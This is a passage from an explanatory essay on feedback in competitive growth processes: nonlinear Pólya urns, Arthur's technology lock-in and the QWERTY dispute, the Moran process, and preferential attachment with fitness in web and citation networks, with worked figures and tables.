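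## How the strength of feedback decides the outcome

In both the urn and preferential attachment, a competitor with twice the holdings is twice as likely to gain the next unit. Real feedback may be weaker or stronger, so we can make the chance of the next gain proportional to fitness × holdings^γ, where γ is the feedback exponent. Having twice a rival's holdings then multiplies the odds of gaining the next unit by 1.4 at γ = 0.5, by 2 at γ = 1 and by 4 at γ = 2. At γ = 0 holdings have no effect, which is the constant edge from the first section.

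*Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) works out the long-run shares for this model and many variants. The kind of outcome changes at γ = 1. Its results imply the following for a competitor with a 5% edge over a single rival.

| Feedback exponent γ | Better side's share in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 51.2% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% |
| 0.9 | 62.0% |
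| 0.99 | 99.2% |
| 1 | tends to 100% |
| Above 1 | tends to 100% in some runs and to 0% in the others |

### Below γ = 1, early luck washes out

Suppose the better side holds ρ times as much as its rival. Its odds of gaining the next unit are rρ^γ to one. Its share tends to rise if these odds are higher than ρ and fall if they are lower. The share tends to stay the same when ρ = rρ^γ, which gives ρ = r^(1/(1−γ)). With r = 1.05, ρ is 1.05² ≈ 1.10 at γ = 0.5 and 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 at γ = 0.9.

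This formula doesn't include the starting holdings. Gottfried and Grosskinsky prove that the shares converge to the same values in every run, regardless of where they start or what happens early on. Feedback of this kind amplifies a difference in ability and eventually removes the effect of luck.

The better side can take a very long time to catch up, though. If it starts with 10 units and its rival with 100, and both grow at their average rates, they draw level at about 21,500 units each when γ = 0.5 and at about 1.2 billion each when γ = 0.9.

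Between equal competitors, the shares converge to 50% each, but one side can still stay ahead permanently. Gottfried and Grosskinsky report that if γ is above 0.5, the lead changes hands only finitely often. The convergence can be slow. At γ = 0.9, the total must grow about a thousandfold to halve the leader's distance from 50%. A permanent lead of this kind isn't dominance, because the leader's share still approaches 50%.

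### At γ = 1, any edge is enough

With proportional feedback (γ = 1), the better side's odds of the next gain are rρ, which always exceeds ρ. Its share therefore tends to 100%, though Jiang and colleagues show that it may take an extremely long time even to get ahead. The worse side keeps gaining units forever, but at an ever lower rate. If the two sides have exactly equal fitness, the share settles at a random value, as in the Pólya urn. Any difference in ability, however small, therefore decides the long-run outcome.

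### Above γ = 1, one side takes everything

The proof that one side takes everything replaces the sequence of draws with two independent clocks. Each side's wait for its next unit follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/(fitness × holdings^γ). When a side's clock rings, it gains a unit, so its next wait is shorter on average.

This gives the same process as the urn because exponential waits have two properties. If two such clocks are running, the chance that a given one rings first is its rate divided by the sum of the rates, which is the urn's probability. And a clock that has not yet rung has the same distribution of remaining time as a new one, so the time the rival's clock has been running does not change these chances.

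At γ = 2, a side with fitness 1 and one unit waits an average time of 1 for its next unit, then 1/4, then 1/9, and so on. These average waits add up to about 1.64, so its holdings become infinite in a finite time. The same is true of its rival, and the probability that both get there at the same moment is zero. When the faster side's holdings become infinite, the slower side still has a finite number of units, so the faster side wins every draw after some point.

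At γ = 1, each side's average waits between gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. These add up to infinity, so neither side can make infinitely many gains in finite time, and both keep gaining. The sum is finite only if γ is above 1.

When each side starts with one unit, a 5% edge shortens each of the better side's waits by about 5%, which reduces its average total wait from 1.64 to 1.57. The standard deviation of that total is about 1, so luck mostly decides which side finishes first. When both sides start with more units, the total is a sum of many small waits of similar length, so chance largely averages out.

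| Starting units on each side (γ = 2, r = 1.05) | Runs in which the better side takes everything in the end |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 10 | 57% |
| 100 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 97% |

When each side starts with one unit, one side often wins every draw. The better side does so in 29% of runs, and the worse side in 26%.

Large starting holdings favour the better side only if the two sides start nearly equal. Gottfried and Grosskinsky show that, for large holdings, the likely winner is the side with the higher fitness multiplied by starting holdings raised to the power γ − 1. At γ = 2, a 5% edge in fitness can make up for a head start of at most 5%. If both sides start with 1,000 units, the better side has a 97% chance of winning, but if its rival starts with 1,100, that chance falls to about 3%. At γ = 1.1, the same edge can make up for a head start of up to 63%.

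If feedback grows exponentially with holdings and the starting holdings are large enough, the side that starts with the larger share almost always wins, even if the other side is much fitter.

### Where a share can settle

In *Non-Linear Urn Processes* (1987), the economist W. Brian Arthur and the mathematicians Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski study a more general case, in which the chance of the next gain can be almost any function of current shares. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) dates the two-colour model to 1980 and notes that Arthur's group found it independently in 1983.

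Their argument is easiest to follow on a graph with the current share on the horizontal axis and the chance of the next gain on the vertical axis. In the ordinary Pólya urn the two are always equal, so its curve is the diagonal. The share tends to rise where a curve lies above the diagonal and fall where it lies below. The table gives some points on the curves for a competitor with a 5% edge.

| Current share | Chance of next gain, γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
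|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34% | 21% | 6% |
| 40% | 46% | 41% | 32% |
| 60% | 56% | 61% | 70% |
| 80% | 68% | 81% | 94% |

At γ = 0.5, the curve starts above the diagonal and crosses it once, at 52.4%. The share drifts towards this crossing from either side, so the crossing is stable. At γ = 2, the curve is S-shaped and crosses the diagonal from below at 48.8%. A share slightly under 48.8% tends to fall and one slightly over it tends to rise, so this crossing is unstable, and only 0% and 100% are stable. At γ = 1, the curve stays just above the diagonal throughout, and only 100% is stable.

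Arthur and colleagues prove that the share converges to a stable point under fairly general conditions. Each new unit moves the share less than the one before, but the average pull shrinks only in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of units. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, the process does not stall before it reaches a stable point.

A curve can also cross the diagonal several times. If it has stable crossings at 20% and 80%, for example, early luck determines which one the share approaches, but neither side takes the whole market.

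A small change in the process can alter which final shares are possible. In one example, firms in an industry spin off new firms one at a time. If each new firm stays in its parent's region, the regions' shares follow a Pólya urn and settle at random values. If new firms instead have a fixed positive chance of moving from any region to any other, the shares converge to one predetermined pattern.

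### Rival technologies

Arthur applied the idea to technologies that improve as more people adopt them. His best-known paper on it is *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), sets out the model in full.

Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each adoption of a technology makes that technology more valuable to later buyers, so someone who naturally prefers A will choose B if B is far enough ahead.

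Suppose buyers who prefer A switch once B leads by 30 adoptions, and buyers who prefer B switch once A leads by 10. Until either group switches, each purchase is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. A has a 30/40, or 75%, chance of reaching its lead of 10 before B reaches its lead of 30, and the contest takes 300 buyers on average. After that, every buyer chooses the leader, which is lock-in in the strict sense.

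If adoption instead makes a technology less valuable, for example by driving up the price of its inputs, buyers switch to whichever technology is behind. The market then splits evenly in the long run.

The worse technology can win even without any luck. Suppose all buyers are alike, and technology A is worth 10 plus 1 for each earlier adopter, while technology B is worth 8 plus 3 for each earlier adopter. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so on, so every re-run would end the same way. After ten adoptions A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 38 if those ten buyers had chosen it. A single fitness number can't describe this case, because A is better when neither has any adopters and B is better when both have many.

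Markets with some increasing returns don't always end with one winner. Arthur notes that if the gains from adoption level off, both technologies can survive. He also cites cotton spinning, where two types of machine shared the market until the 1920s because they suited different grades of cotton.

### The QWERTY dispute

Arthur and the economic historian Paul David both used the QWERTY keyboard as a leading example of lock-in. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (Kay, 2011) summarises David's 1985 account. Typists' skills and employers' machines had to match, so each group had a reason to choose the layout the other already used. A common layout also made training and hiring cheaper, and typists who had learned one layout found it hard to unlearn.

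QWERTY is a case of the worse competitor winning only if some other layout is better. The usual candidate is the Dvorak keyboard, invented in 1932. In 1944 the US Navy retrained fourteen typists on it. *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a page sympathetic to the design, reports that they needed 52 hours on average to regain their old speed and ended up 74% faster. This evidence is weak because the sample was tiny and the typists were compared with their own earlier speeds, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The Library of Congress (2023) adds that August Dvorak was then a Navy commander whose job was to find ways to speed up the Navy's production. After another trial in 1956, the US government decided to keep QWERTY.

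In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reviewed typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the early competition between keyboards. They found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak, and concluded that QWERTY was about as good as any alternative.

Kay replies that three of the ergonomic studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite in their own article found Dvorak to be 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster than QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis saw no clear advantage in this, but Kay argues that even an edge of that size should be enough to win in an ordinary competitive market, so something must have blocked it.

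I think Liebowitz and Margolis are right that nobody has shown QWERTY to be much worse than its rivals, and Kay is right that this doesn't refute lock-in. If feedback is stronger than proportional, a new layout with almost no users would probably fail whether it was 5% better or no better at all, so we can't infer from Dvorak's failure whether the better keyboard lost.

It is also doubtful that QWERTY won by luck. Early typewriters jammed when neighbouring typebars were struck in quick succession, and Kay concludes that QWERTY came about as close to solving this problem as its designers could have hoped. If that is why it won, QWERTY might well win again if history were re-run from 1873. It would then be a design that suited the first machines and stayed in use after they were gone. Arthur considered this the most common way real markets get locked in, and acknowledged that none of his formal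 models described it.

### Estimates of γ in real networks

Researchers estimate γ by measuring how quickly nodes with different numbers of links gain new ones. Kunegis, Blattner and Moser (2013) did this for a range of online networks and found that γ was below 1 for communication and contact networks and above 1 for interaction networks. Scientific co-authorship networks also show signs of a γ below 1. For citations and the physical internet, a power of the number of existing links closely approximates the measured rates.

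These estimates must be precise to determine which regime a network is in, because exponents of 0.9 and 1.1 have opposite long-run implications. Over moderate growth, the difference is smaller but still noticeable. Suppose two equally fit nodes start with 200 and 100 links and grow at their average rates until the leader has 200,000. The leader's two-to-one advantage shrinks to 1.4 to one at γ = 0.9 and grows to 3.8 to one at γ = 1.1.

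Differences in ability can also bias the estimate. Suppose a node's existing links have no effect on how fast it gains new ones, so that γ is 0, and each node gains links at its own constant rate. A node with twice the rate of another of the same age will have about twice as many links and will keep gaining them twice as fast. Plotting new links against existing links for these nodes will give an exponent of about 1, even though there is no feedback.

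## How long a small edge takes to show through the noise

With proportional feedback, a competitor with a 5% edge eventually holds nearly everything, but this may take longer than any real contest lasts. A useful comparison is a contest without feedback in which the better side wins each unit with probability 51.2%.

The better side wins 51.2% of the units and its rival wins 48.8%, so after n units the better side's average lead is about 0.0244n. Luck makes the lead vary around this average, with a standard deviation of about √n. After 100 units, the average lead is 2.4 and the standard deviation is 10, so the better side is ahead in only 56% of runs. After 1,000 units, it is ahead in 77%. After 10,000, the average lead is 244 and the standard deviation is 100, so it is ahead in 99%.

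By then its lead is also fairly safe. The chance that the two sides ever draw level again is about 1.5% after 10,000 units and about one in 10¹⁴ after 100,000.

### Feedback from one unit each

Now suppose that feedback is proportional and each side starts with one unit. This contest is easy to analyse if we give every unit its own clock, like those in the last section. When a clock rings, the unit's owner gains another unit with a new clock. Each of the rival's clocks rings once per time period on average, and each of the better side's rings 1.05 times. This process gives the same probabilities as the urn.

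Neither side's clocks depend on the other side's holdings, so the two sides grow as independent populations. Janson (2025), in *A note on Pólya urns*, applies this method to an urn where one colour gains more balls per draw than the other. He shows that each population, divided by its average growth, settles at a random positive value.

Let G be the growth factor, the average factor by which the rival's holdings multiply. Over the same time, the better side's holdings multiply by G^r on average. Each side's actual holdings are its average holdings times a random factor, U for the better side and V for its rival. *A random walk among random graphs* (2024) shows that when a population starts with one member, this factor tends to an exponential distribution with mean 1.

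The better side leads if G^r × U is greater than G × V, or in other words if V is less than aU, where a = G^(r−1). V and aU are like the waits on two clocks, with rates 1 and 1/a. The clock with wait V rings first with probability 1/(1 + 1/a), so the chance that the better side leads is

a/(1 + a), where a = G^(r−1).

With r = 1.05, a is the twentieth root of G. At G = 10,000, a is only 1.58, so the better side has a 61% chance of leading. That chance rises to 67% when G is a million and 74% when G is a billion.

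When G reaches 10,000, the two sides together hold about 26,000 units on average. Without feedback, the better side would lead in more than 99.99% of runs after that many units. With feedback, a 90% chance of leading requires a = 9, so G must be 9²⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. If the rival's holdings doubled every year, G would take 63 years to reach that level.

### Larger starting stocks

A side that starts with a hundred units is like a hundred one-unit populations added together, so much of the luck cancels out. According to *The Pólya Web* (2026), the random factor for a start of k units follows a gamma distribution with mean k and standard deviation √k. The standard deviation is 100% of the mean for a start of one unit and 10% for a start of a hundred.

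When each side has a hundred units, we can estimate the better side's chance of leading by using logarithms. The better side leads if ln V − ln U is less than ln a. Each logarithm has a standard deviation of about 0.10, so their difference, which we treat as normal, has one of about 0.14. At G = 10, ln a is 0.05 × ln 10 = 0.115, or 0.81 standard deviations, so the better side leads in 79% of runs. At G = 10,000, ln a is 0.46, or 3.2 standard deviations, and the better side leads in 99.9% of runs.

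The table gives the chance that the better side leads, with ties counted as half.

| Starting units on each side | G = 10 | G = 10,000 | G = 1 million | G = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 61% | 67% | 74% |
| 10 | 60% | 84% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 79% | 99.9% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

These figures use the distributions that hold after much growth, which slightly overstate the noise early on. At G = 10, an exact calculation for a hundred units each gives 80% instead of 79%.

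If each side starts with 100 units, the better side has a 90% chance of leading once its rival's holdings have grown by a factor of about 36. That factor rises to about 120,000 if each starts with ten units, and to 1.2 × 10¹⁹ if each starts with one.

*Cooperation in Microbial Populations* (2019) makes a similar point about bacteria. Chance affects the composition of a growing population more than fitness differences do while the population is small, but the influence of fitness increases relative to chance as the population grows. In one experiment it describes, researchers mixed two strains of *Pseudomonas putida*, diluted the mixture into many small cultures and let them grow under conditions equivalent to an ordinary Pólya urn.

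When both sides start with more, the better side is more likely to lead, but its median lead is no larger. In the median run from equal starts, it holds *a* times as much as its rival, whether they began with one unit each or a hundred. At G = 10,000 that gives it a share of 61%, so a better side that started with a hundred units is almost certain to be ahead but far from dominant. A median share of 90% still requires G to be about 1.2 × 10¹⁹.

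### The time until the last tie

A side that leads now may still fall behind later, so Jiang and colleagues measure the length of a contest by the time of its last tie, after which one side leads forever.

Researchers have studied how fast the chance of a tie at or after step t falls as t grows, both with feedback and without it (a random walk).

| | Equal fitness | 5% edge, one unit each |
|---|---|---|
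| No feedback | Does not fall, because ties never stop | Falls exponentially |
| Proportional feedback | Falls as t^(−0.5) | Falls no faster than t^(−0.05) |

With feedback, the chance falls as a power law in t. If the better side starts with x units, Jiang and colleagues prove that the size of the exponent lies between (r − 1)(x − 1/r) and (r − 1)x. For a 5% edge, that range is 0.002 to 0.05 when x = 1, and 4.95 to 5 when x = 100. They call the constants in their bounds "pretty loose", so the bounds indicate how quickly the chance falls but not how large it is.

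With an exponent of 0.05, once t is large, increasing it a thousandfold reduces the chance of a later tie by only 29%. The chance would fall by 97% with an exponent of 0.5, and by a factor of 10¹⁵ with an exponent of 5. For a 5% edge, the average time until the last tie is infinite if the better side starts with 20 units or fewer.

The exponent depends on the better side's starting stock because a very late tie usually requires that side to have had a very bad start. In the population model, this means the better side's random factor U must be close to zero. If that side starts with x units, the chance that U falls below a small number ε is about ε^x/x!, since all x populations that make up its holdings must do badly. To keep the better side behind until the growth factor reaches G, U must be of the order of 1/a, which equals G^(−(r−1)). The chance of this falls as G^(−(r−1)x), which matches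 the upper limit on the exponent.

The rival's starting stock has much less effect on the exponent. When Jiang and colleagues raised the starting stock from one unit to three in simulations at r = 1.2, long contests became more common, but the chance of a late tie fell at nearly the same rate.

### The struggle of the fittest

A slight edge makes an otherwise endless contest fairly short when there is no feedback, but with feedback it can make very long contests more likely. Jiang and colleagues call this the "struggle of the fittest". It happens when r is below 1 + 1/(2x), where r is 1 plus the edge and x is the number of units the better side starts with. For a 5% edge, the better side must start with fewer than ten units.

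This seemingly paradoxical result follows from what happens to an early lead. When the sides are equal, their shares settle at random values, so a side that has moved well ahead will probably stay ahead, with no more ties. When one side is slightly better, it must eventually take the lead, so an early lead for the worse side guarantees a later tie. That tie takes longer to occur when the edge is smaller.

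Jiang and colleagues illustrate this by running the contest with the same sequence of random numbers at several fitness ratios. At r = 1, the two sides are equally fit, and the one that is less fit in the other runs soon wins. At r = 1.1, the better side trails for a long time and takes over after 69,426 steps. At r = 1.2 and r = 1.5, the better side wins quickly.

These long contests are rarely close. From an even start, the chance of at least n ties is at most (2/(r + 1))^(n−1), counting the start as a tie. A contest with a 5% edge therefore averages at most 41 ties, however long it lasts. The worse side can lead without interruption for most of the contest. By the time the better side draws level, both sides have large holdings, so a single gain barely changes the odds. The contest then behaves much like one without feedback, and the better side soon pulls away.

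This depends on feedback being proportional. *On the Duration and Intensity of Competitions in Nonlinear Pólya Urn Processes* (Jiang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) shows that when feedback is weaker than that and one side is better, the chance of a late tie falls faster than any power of t.

A more skilled competitor also has to stay in the contest long enough for its edge to show. Jiang and colleagues warn that it may burn out first. Their model excludes this possibility because units never disappear, but a real firm that runs out of money while trailing has no chance to catch up.

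### When one side's gain replaces the other's

The urn model fits contests in which the total grows. *Non-Selective Evolution of Growing Populations* makes this point about bacterial cultures. Hardly any cells die while a culture grows exponentially, so neither of two strains can disappear. But if the total is fixed, one side can grow only by replacing the other, and early bad luck can eliminate the better side.

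The standard model of such a contest is the Moran process, which dates from 1958. *Counterintuitive properties of the fixation time in network-structured populations* (Hindersin and Traulsen, 2014) describes it for N individuals of two types, one r times as fit as the other. At each step, one individual reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces another individual at random. The process ends when one type has taken over the population, which biologists call fixation.

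A type with more copies has more offspring but also loses more copies to replacement, and these effects cancel. Many steps leave the numbers unchanged, but when they change, the fitter type is r times as likely to gain a copy as to lose one, however many copies it has. With r = 1.05, each change is a gain with probability 51.2%. The type's numbers therefore move like the lead in a contest without feedback, except that they stop changing at zero or N.

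Keller and Uğurlu (2024), in *Fixation probability in Moran-like Processes on graphs*, derive the chance of takeover from a quantity whose average never changes. If the fitter type has i copies, the quantity is r^(−i). At the next change it becomes r^(−i−1) with probability r/(r + 1), or r^(−i+1) with probability 1/(r + 1), and these average to r^(−i). At the end it equals r^(−N) if the fitter type has taken over and 1 if it has died out. So if P is the chance of takeover from i copies,

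r^(−i) = P × r^(−N) + (1 − P) × 1,

which gives

P = (1 − r^(−i))/(1 − r^(−N)).

When the types are equally fit, P is simply i/N. The table gives P for several starting numbers.

| Copies at the start | 5% edge, N = 100 | 5% edge, N = 1 million | Equal fitness, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 1% |
| 10 | 39% | 39% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 91% | 50% |

A single copy with a 5% fitness edge is nearly five times as likely to take over a population of 100 as a copy with no edge, but it still dies out in 95% of runs. The fitter type's chance of taking over depends far more on its number of copies than on its share of the population. Fifty copies have almost the same chance in a population of a million as in a population of a hundred, because the fitter type is most likely to die out while it is rare.

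In the urn, when each side starts with fifty units, the rival's holdings must grow about 280-fold before the better side has a 92% chance of leading, which matches its chance of winning in the Moran process. In the other 8% of urn runs, the better side is behind at that point but will eventually overtake, whereas a loss in the Moran process is final.

Takeover can also be slow. By Hindersin and Traulsen's formula, a single copy with a 5% edge that takes over a population of 100 needs about 7,700 births on average to do so. A single copy with no edge that takes over needs about 9,800.

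These figures assume that anyone can replace anyone else. Hindersin and Traulsen also study networks in which individuals can replace only their neighbours. If everyone has the same number of neighbours, the chance of takeover does not change. Keller and Uğurlu argue that the original proof of this result had a gap, and provide a new one.

Other networks can make the fitter type more likely to take over but slow its spread. In a star of four individuals, one in the centre and three linked only to it, a fitter newcomer is more likely to take over than in a fully mixed population. But when a newcomer that is only as fit as the others takes over, it needs about 23 steps on average, compared with nine in the mixed population.

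### Edge, stock and growth

In a growing contest with proportional feedback and equal starts, three quantities decide whether the edge shows: its size, the stock each side holds when feedback begins, and how much growth follows. If each side starts with x units, and x is at least about ten, the better side's advantage in standard deviations of luck is approximately

(r − 1) × ln G × √(x/2).

The better side has a 90% chance of leading when its expected lead is 1.28 standard deviations, and a 99% chance when it is 2.33. Doubling the edge from 5% to 10% doubles the expected lead in standard deviations. Quadrupling the starting stock also doubles it, as does squaring the growth factor, for example from 1,000 to a million. Without feedback, quadrupling the number of units is enough to double it.

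The size of the edge matters most when the starting stock is tiny. If each competitor starts with one unit, a 90% chance that the better one leads requires growth by a factor of 1.2 × 10¹⁹ with a 5% edge, about 3.5 billion with a 10% edge, and only 81 with a 50% edge.

The formula assumes that luck affects each unit separately. If luck instead changes a competitor's whole growth rate, a larger stock does not average it out.

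Feedback may begin long after the contest starts, and the stock that matters is the one each side holds at that point. If feedback begins only after the first 10,000 units, the better side has about 51.2% of them on average and is ahead in 99% of runs. Because each side already has about 5,000 units, luck in all the later draws combined typically moves the share by only about half a percentage point.

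## When a better late entrant overtakes an incumbent

In the last section, both competitors started at the same time, but a better firm, web page or research paper often enters long after the current leader. A late entrant that is only as good as its rivals almost never catches up. If it is better and feedback is proportional, it eventually catches up on average, but how long that takes depends heavily on how late it enters and how much better it is.

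### Adding fitness to preferential attachment

*Competition and multiscaling in evolving networks* (Bianconi and Barabási, 2001) extends preferential attachment by letting nodes differ in ability. Each new node gets a permanent fitness, drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Each new link goes to an existing node with probability proportional to that node's fitness times its number of links. A web page's fitness might reflect its content, and a cited paper's fitness might reflect the importance of its findings.

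Suppose one node arrives at each step and makes m links. A node with fitness f and k links then gains new ones at an average rate of m × fk/S, where S is the sum of fitness × links over all nodes. In a large network S grows steadily, as Cmt for some constant C, so the rate is fk/(Ct). For a node that enters at time t₀ with m links, the solution is

k = m(t/t₀)^(f/C).

Each node's number of links still grows as a power of time, but the exponent is now the node's fitness divided by a constant C, which depends on the fitness of the other nodes. If all nodes have fitness 1, C is 2 and every exponent is 1/2, which is the square-root law of the model without fitness. If fitness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, C is 1.255. When such a network grows a hundredfold, a node with fitness 1 multiplies its links by 39 on average, and a node with fitness 0.5 by 6.3.

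### The overtaking time

Let an incumbent enter at time t₁ with exponent β, and let a rival that is r times as fit enter at time t₂. The rival's exponent is rβ. On average they draw level when

(t/t₁)^β = (t/t₂)^(rβ).

Solving for t gives

t = t₁ × (t₂/t₁)^(r/(r−1)).

The incumbent's exponent cancels out, so only the entry times and the fitness ratio matter.

Suppose the incumbent enters at time 1 with exponent 0.5 and the rival enters at time 10, when the incumbent has 3.2 times as many links as a newcomer. If the rival is 50% fitter, its exponent is 0.75 and it catches up at time 10³, or 1,000. If it is 5% fitter, it catches up at time 10²¹. One node arrives per step, so these times are also the number of nodes the network must have by then.

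| Rival's edge | Rival enters at time 2 | At time 10 | At time 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1 million | 10²¹ | 10⁴² |
| 10% | 2,048 | 10¹¹ | 10²² |
| 20% | 64 | 1 million | 10¹² |
| 50% | 8 | 1,000 | 1 million |

The rule is simpler if the network doubles in size at regular intervals. The time a rival needs to catch up after it enters is then its delay divided by its edge. A rival that enters a year late needs 20 years with a 5% edge, and two years with a 50% edge.

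These times compare averages, and luck can change them greatly. Suppose the rival enters at time 10 and early luck doubles its later size. With a 50% edge, it draws level at about time 60 instead of 1,000, and with a 5% edge, at about 10⁹ instead of 10²¹. Most late entrants that overtake with a small edge will therefore be lucky as well as better.

### How common the best newcomers are

A rival that overtakes one incumbent must still compete with all the fitter nodes that enter later. Whether any node can hold a large share therefore depends on the whole distribution of fitness. *First to Market is not Everything* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) proves that the network behaves in one of three ways, which the paper calls phases.

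If all nodes are equally fit, the network is in the first-mover-advantage phase. The oldest nodes have the most links, but even their share of all links shrinks as newcomers arrive, falling by a factor of about 32 when the network grows a thousandfold.

If fitness varies and very fit newcomers are fairly common, the network is in the fit-get-richer phase. Fitter nodes overtake older ones, and the leaders' shares of links shrink more slowly than they would if all nodes were equally fit. If fitness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of a node with the highest fitness falls to about a quarter of its earlier value when the network grows a thousandfold.

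If very fit newcomers are rare enough, the network enters the innovation-pays-off phase, in which a constant fraction of all links keeps moving to ever fitter nodes.

Counting links gives the boundary between the last two phases. Averaged over all entry times, a node with fitness f receives f/(C − f) links for every link it makes. Every link made is also received, so the average of f/(C − f) over all newcomers must equal 1, which normally fixes C. But C cannot be lower than the highest possible fitness, h, because the fittest nodes would then grow faster than the whole network. If the average of f/(h − f) is below 1, no permitted value of C accounts for all the links, and the remaining links go to nodes with fitness close to h.

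The table applies this test to four distributions with a highest possible fitness of 1.

| How common fitness f is among newcomers | Newcomers within 10% of the top | Average of f/(1 − f) | New links in the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same at every f | 1 in 10 | Infinite | None |
| Proportional to 1 − f | 1 in 100 | 1 | None |
| Proportional to (1 − f)² | 1 in 1,000 | 1/2 | 50% |
| Proportional to (1 − f)⁴ | 1 in 100,000 | 1/4 | 75% |

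The rarer the best newcomers are, the more links they attract, because most nodes are mediocre and receive few links, which leaves more for the exceptions. *Robust analysis of preferential attachment models with fitness* (2013) derives this concentration without relying on the details of the attachment rule.

### Does one node keep a fixed share?

In a companion paper, *Bose-Einstein condensation in complex networks*, Bianconi and Barabási predicted that a single winner would emerge in the third case. They compared the network to a gas in which a fixed fraction of the particles collects at the lowest energy level. By analogy, the fittest node would keep a fixed fraction of all links however large the network became. Their simulations, with up to 100,000 nodes, seemed to support the prediction.

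The prediction was wrong. Dereich, Mailler and Mörters (2016) proved in *Non-extensive condensation in reinforced branching processes* that, for a broad class of fitness distributions including the last two in the table, even the largest node's share of links tends to zero. A growing number of very fit nodes share the extra links. By the time one of them has become large, even fitter nodes have entered and started to grow.

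The lead changes slowly, though. If the density of fitness f is proportional to (1 − f)², their estimates imply that as the network grows from a million nodes to a billion, the number of nodes that entered before the typical leader only about triples, so leaders are still very early entrants.

Bianconi and Barabási suggested that Microsoft's continued dominance of the growing operating system market was a real example of a single winner. The theorem weakens this interpretation, because no single firm in their model would keep its share indefinitely. A permanent leader would be easier to explain if feedback were stronger than proportional, but that leader need not be the fittest firm.

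A single winner can also emerge when newcomers compare candidates directly. *Extensive Condensation in a model of Preferential Attachment with Fitness* (2018) describes a network in which each newcomer draws several candidates, with well-linked nodes more likely to be drawn, and links to the fittest. One node can keep a fixed share of all links. Suppose each newcomer draws two candidates and the fittest node has a small share of the links. That node is about twice as likely to be drawn as it would be with one candidate, and it gets the link whenever it is drawn. It therefore grows as if it were twice as fit as the rest, however small its edge. Direct comparison can help a slightly better late entrant far more than a rule that only makes fitter nodes more likely to be chosen.

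### Web pages

The web was the main example for the model without fitness. In *Experience versus Talent Shapes the Structure of the Web*, Kong, Sarshar and Roychowdhury (2009) tested whether web pages differ in fitness. They used 13 monthly crawls from June 2006 to June 2007, each covering 17,500 hosts and more than 22 million pages. For about 10 million pages that survived the whole year, they estimated a growth exponent from the accumulated number of incoming links. They set the exponent to zero if a page's number of links rose no more than twice during the year, which left only 6.5% of the pages with measurable growth. Among these, the mean exponent was 0.30, and higher exponents were exponentially rarer.

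Their best evidence for differences in fitness comes from pages of the same age. If all pages were equally fit, pages with very many links would be exponentially rare within an age group. Instead, among pages that first appeared in July 2006, the number of links per page followed a power law with exponent 2.0 a year later.

Page deletion provides further evidence that pages differ in fitness. For every 100 pages that appeared on the web, at least 77 disappeared. If all pages were equally fit, the model would give an exponent of about 9.7 for the whole web at this rate of deletion, and large pages would be almost absent. The measured exponent stayed close to 2, as the model predicts when fitness is exponentially distributed.

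Kong and colleagues also asked how often small pages beat large ones. They counted a page as a winner if it started the year with fewer than 1,000 links and ended with more than 1,000. They then chose a cutoff for the starting number of links, so that the number of winners that started below it equalled the number of pages that started above it but failed to reach 1,000. They called the winners that started below the cutoff "talented", and these made up 48% of all winners.

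This figure can be high even though fast growth is rare, because small pages are very numerous. Under the distributions that Kong and colleagues fitted, a growing page has about a 5% chance of reaching 1,000 links if it starts with 100, and about a 41% chance if it starts with 500. There are about 18 pages with 100 links for each page with 500, so about twice as many pages reach 1,000 from 100 links as from 500.

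The 48% figure shows that a page's rank below the top was far from fixed. It does not show how often newcomers displaced the web's leaders, because it excludes pages that already had more than 1,000 links in June 2006.

### Scientific papers

Citations show a stronger advantage for early entrants. In Newman's papers on network theory, average citations fell steeply with order of publication, as the model of equals predicts. His data on "strange matter", a topic in particle physics, show a similar advantage over 24 years. *First-mover advantage explains gender disparities in physics citations* (2021) finds that in pairs of similar physics papers, the earlier one tends to have more citations. Because the papers are similar, the difference is less likely to be due to their content, though the earlier paper has also had more time to collect citations.

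Quality still has a visible effect in Newman's data. If papers were equal in quality, then with the earliest ones excluded, the number of papers should fall exponentially as citations rise. The real distribution had a much longer tail. The papers that did best relative to others of the same date were spread roughly evenly over the ten years.

The better late entrants beat their contemporaries but did not get near the leader. One of these later papers stood 6.5 standard deviations above the average for its date, but it had only 233 citations, less than a tenth as many as the most cited paper in the set. The overtaking formula implies this result for modest edges over a single decade.

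The "strange matter" papers also show that late entrants to a field can get a new chance to attract citations. Papers from around 1999 to 2001 received more citations than the model predicts, which Newman attributes to scientific developments at that time.

### When incumbents age

In the overtaking formula, an incumbent's links attract new ones forever, but real papers go out of date. Golosovsky (2018) reports in *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth* that, among scientific papers with the same number of citations, the rate of new citations falls roughly as the inverse square of a paper's age, after a delay of one to two years. With a one-year delay, an 11-year-old paper gains citations at one twenty-fifth the rate of a three-year-old paper with the same number. This is equivalent to a 25-fold difference in fitness, which is far larger than a 5% edge.

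Golosovsky also describes a model by Wang, Song and Barabási from 2013 that adds ageing to fitness. A paper's rate of new citations is proportional to

fitness × A(age) × (citations so far + c),

where c is a constant that lets an uncited paper receive its first citation. A is an ageing curve that rises, peaks and then declines, and each paper has its own. The whole curve adds up to 1 over a paper's life. If the supply of citations keeps pace with the number of papers competing for them, a paper with fitness f ends with

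c(e^f − 1)

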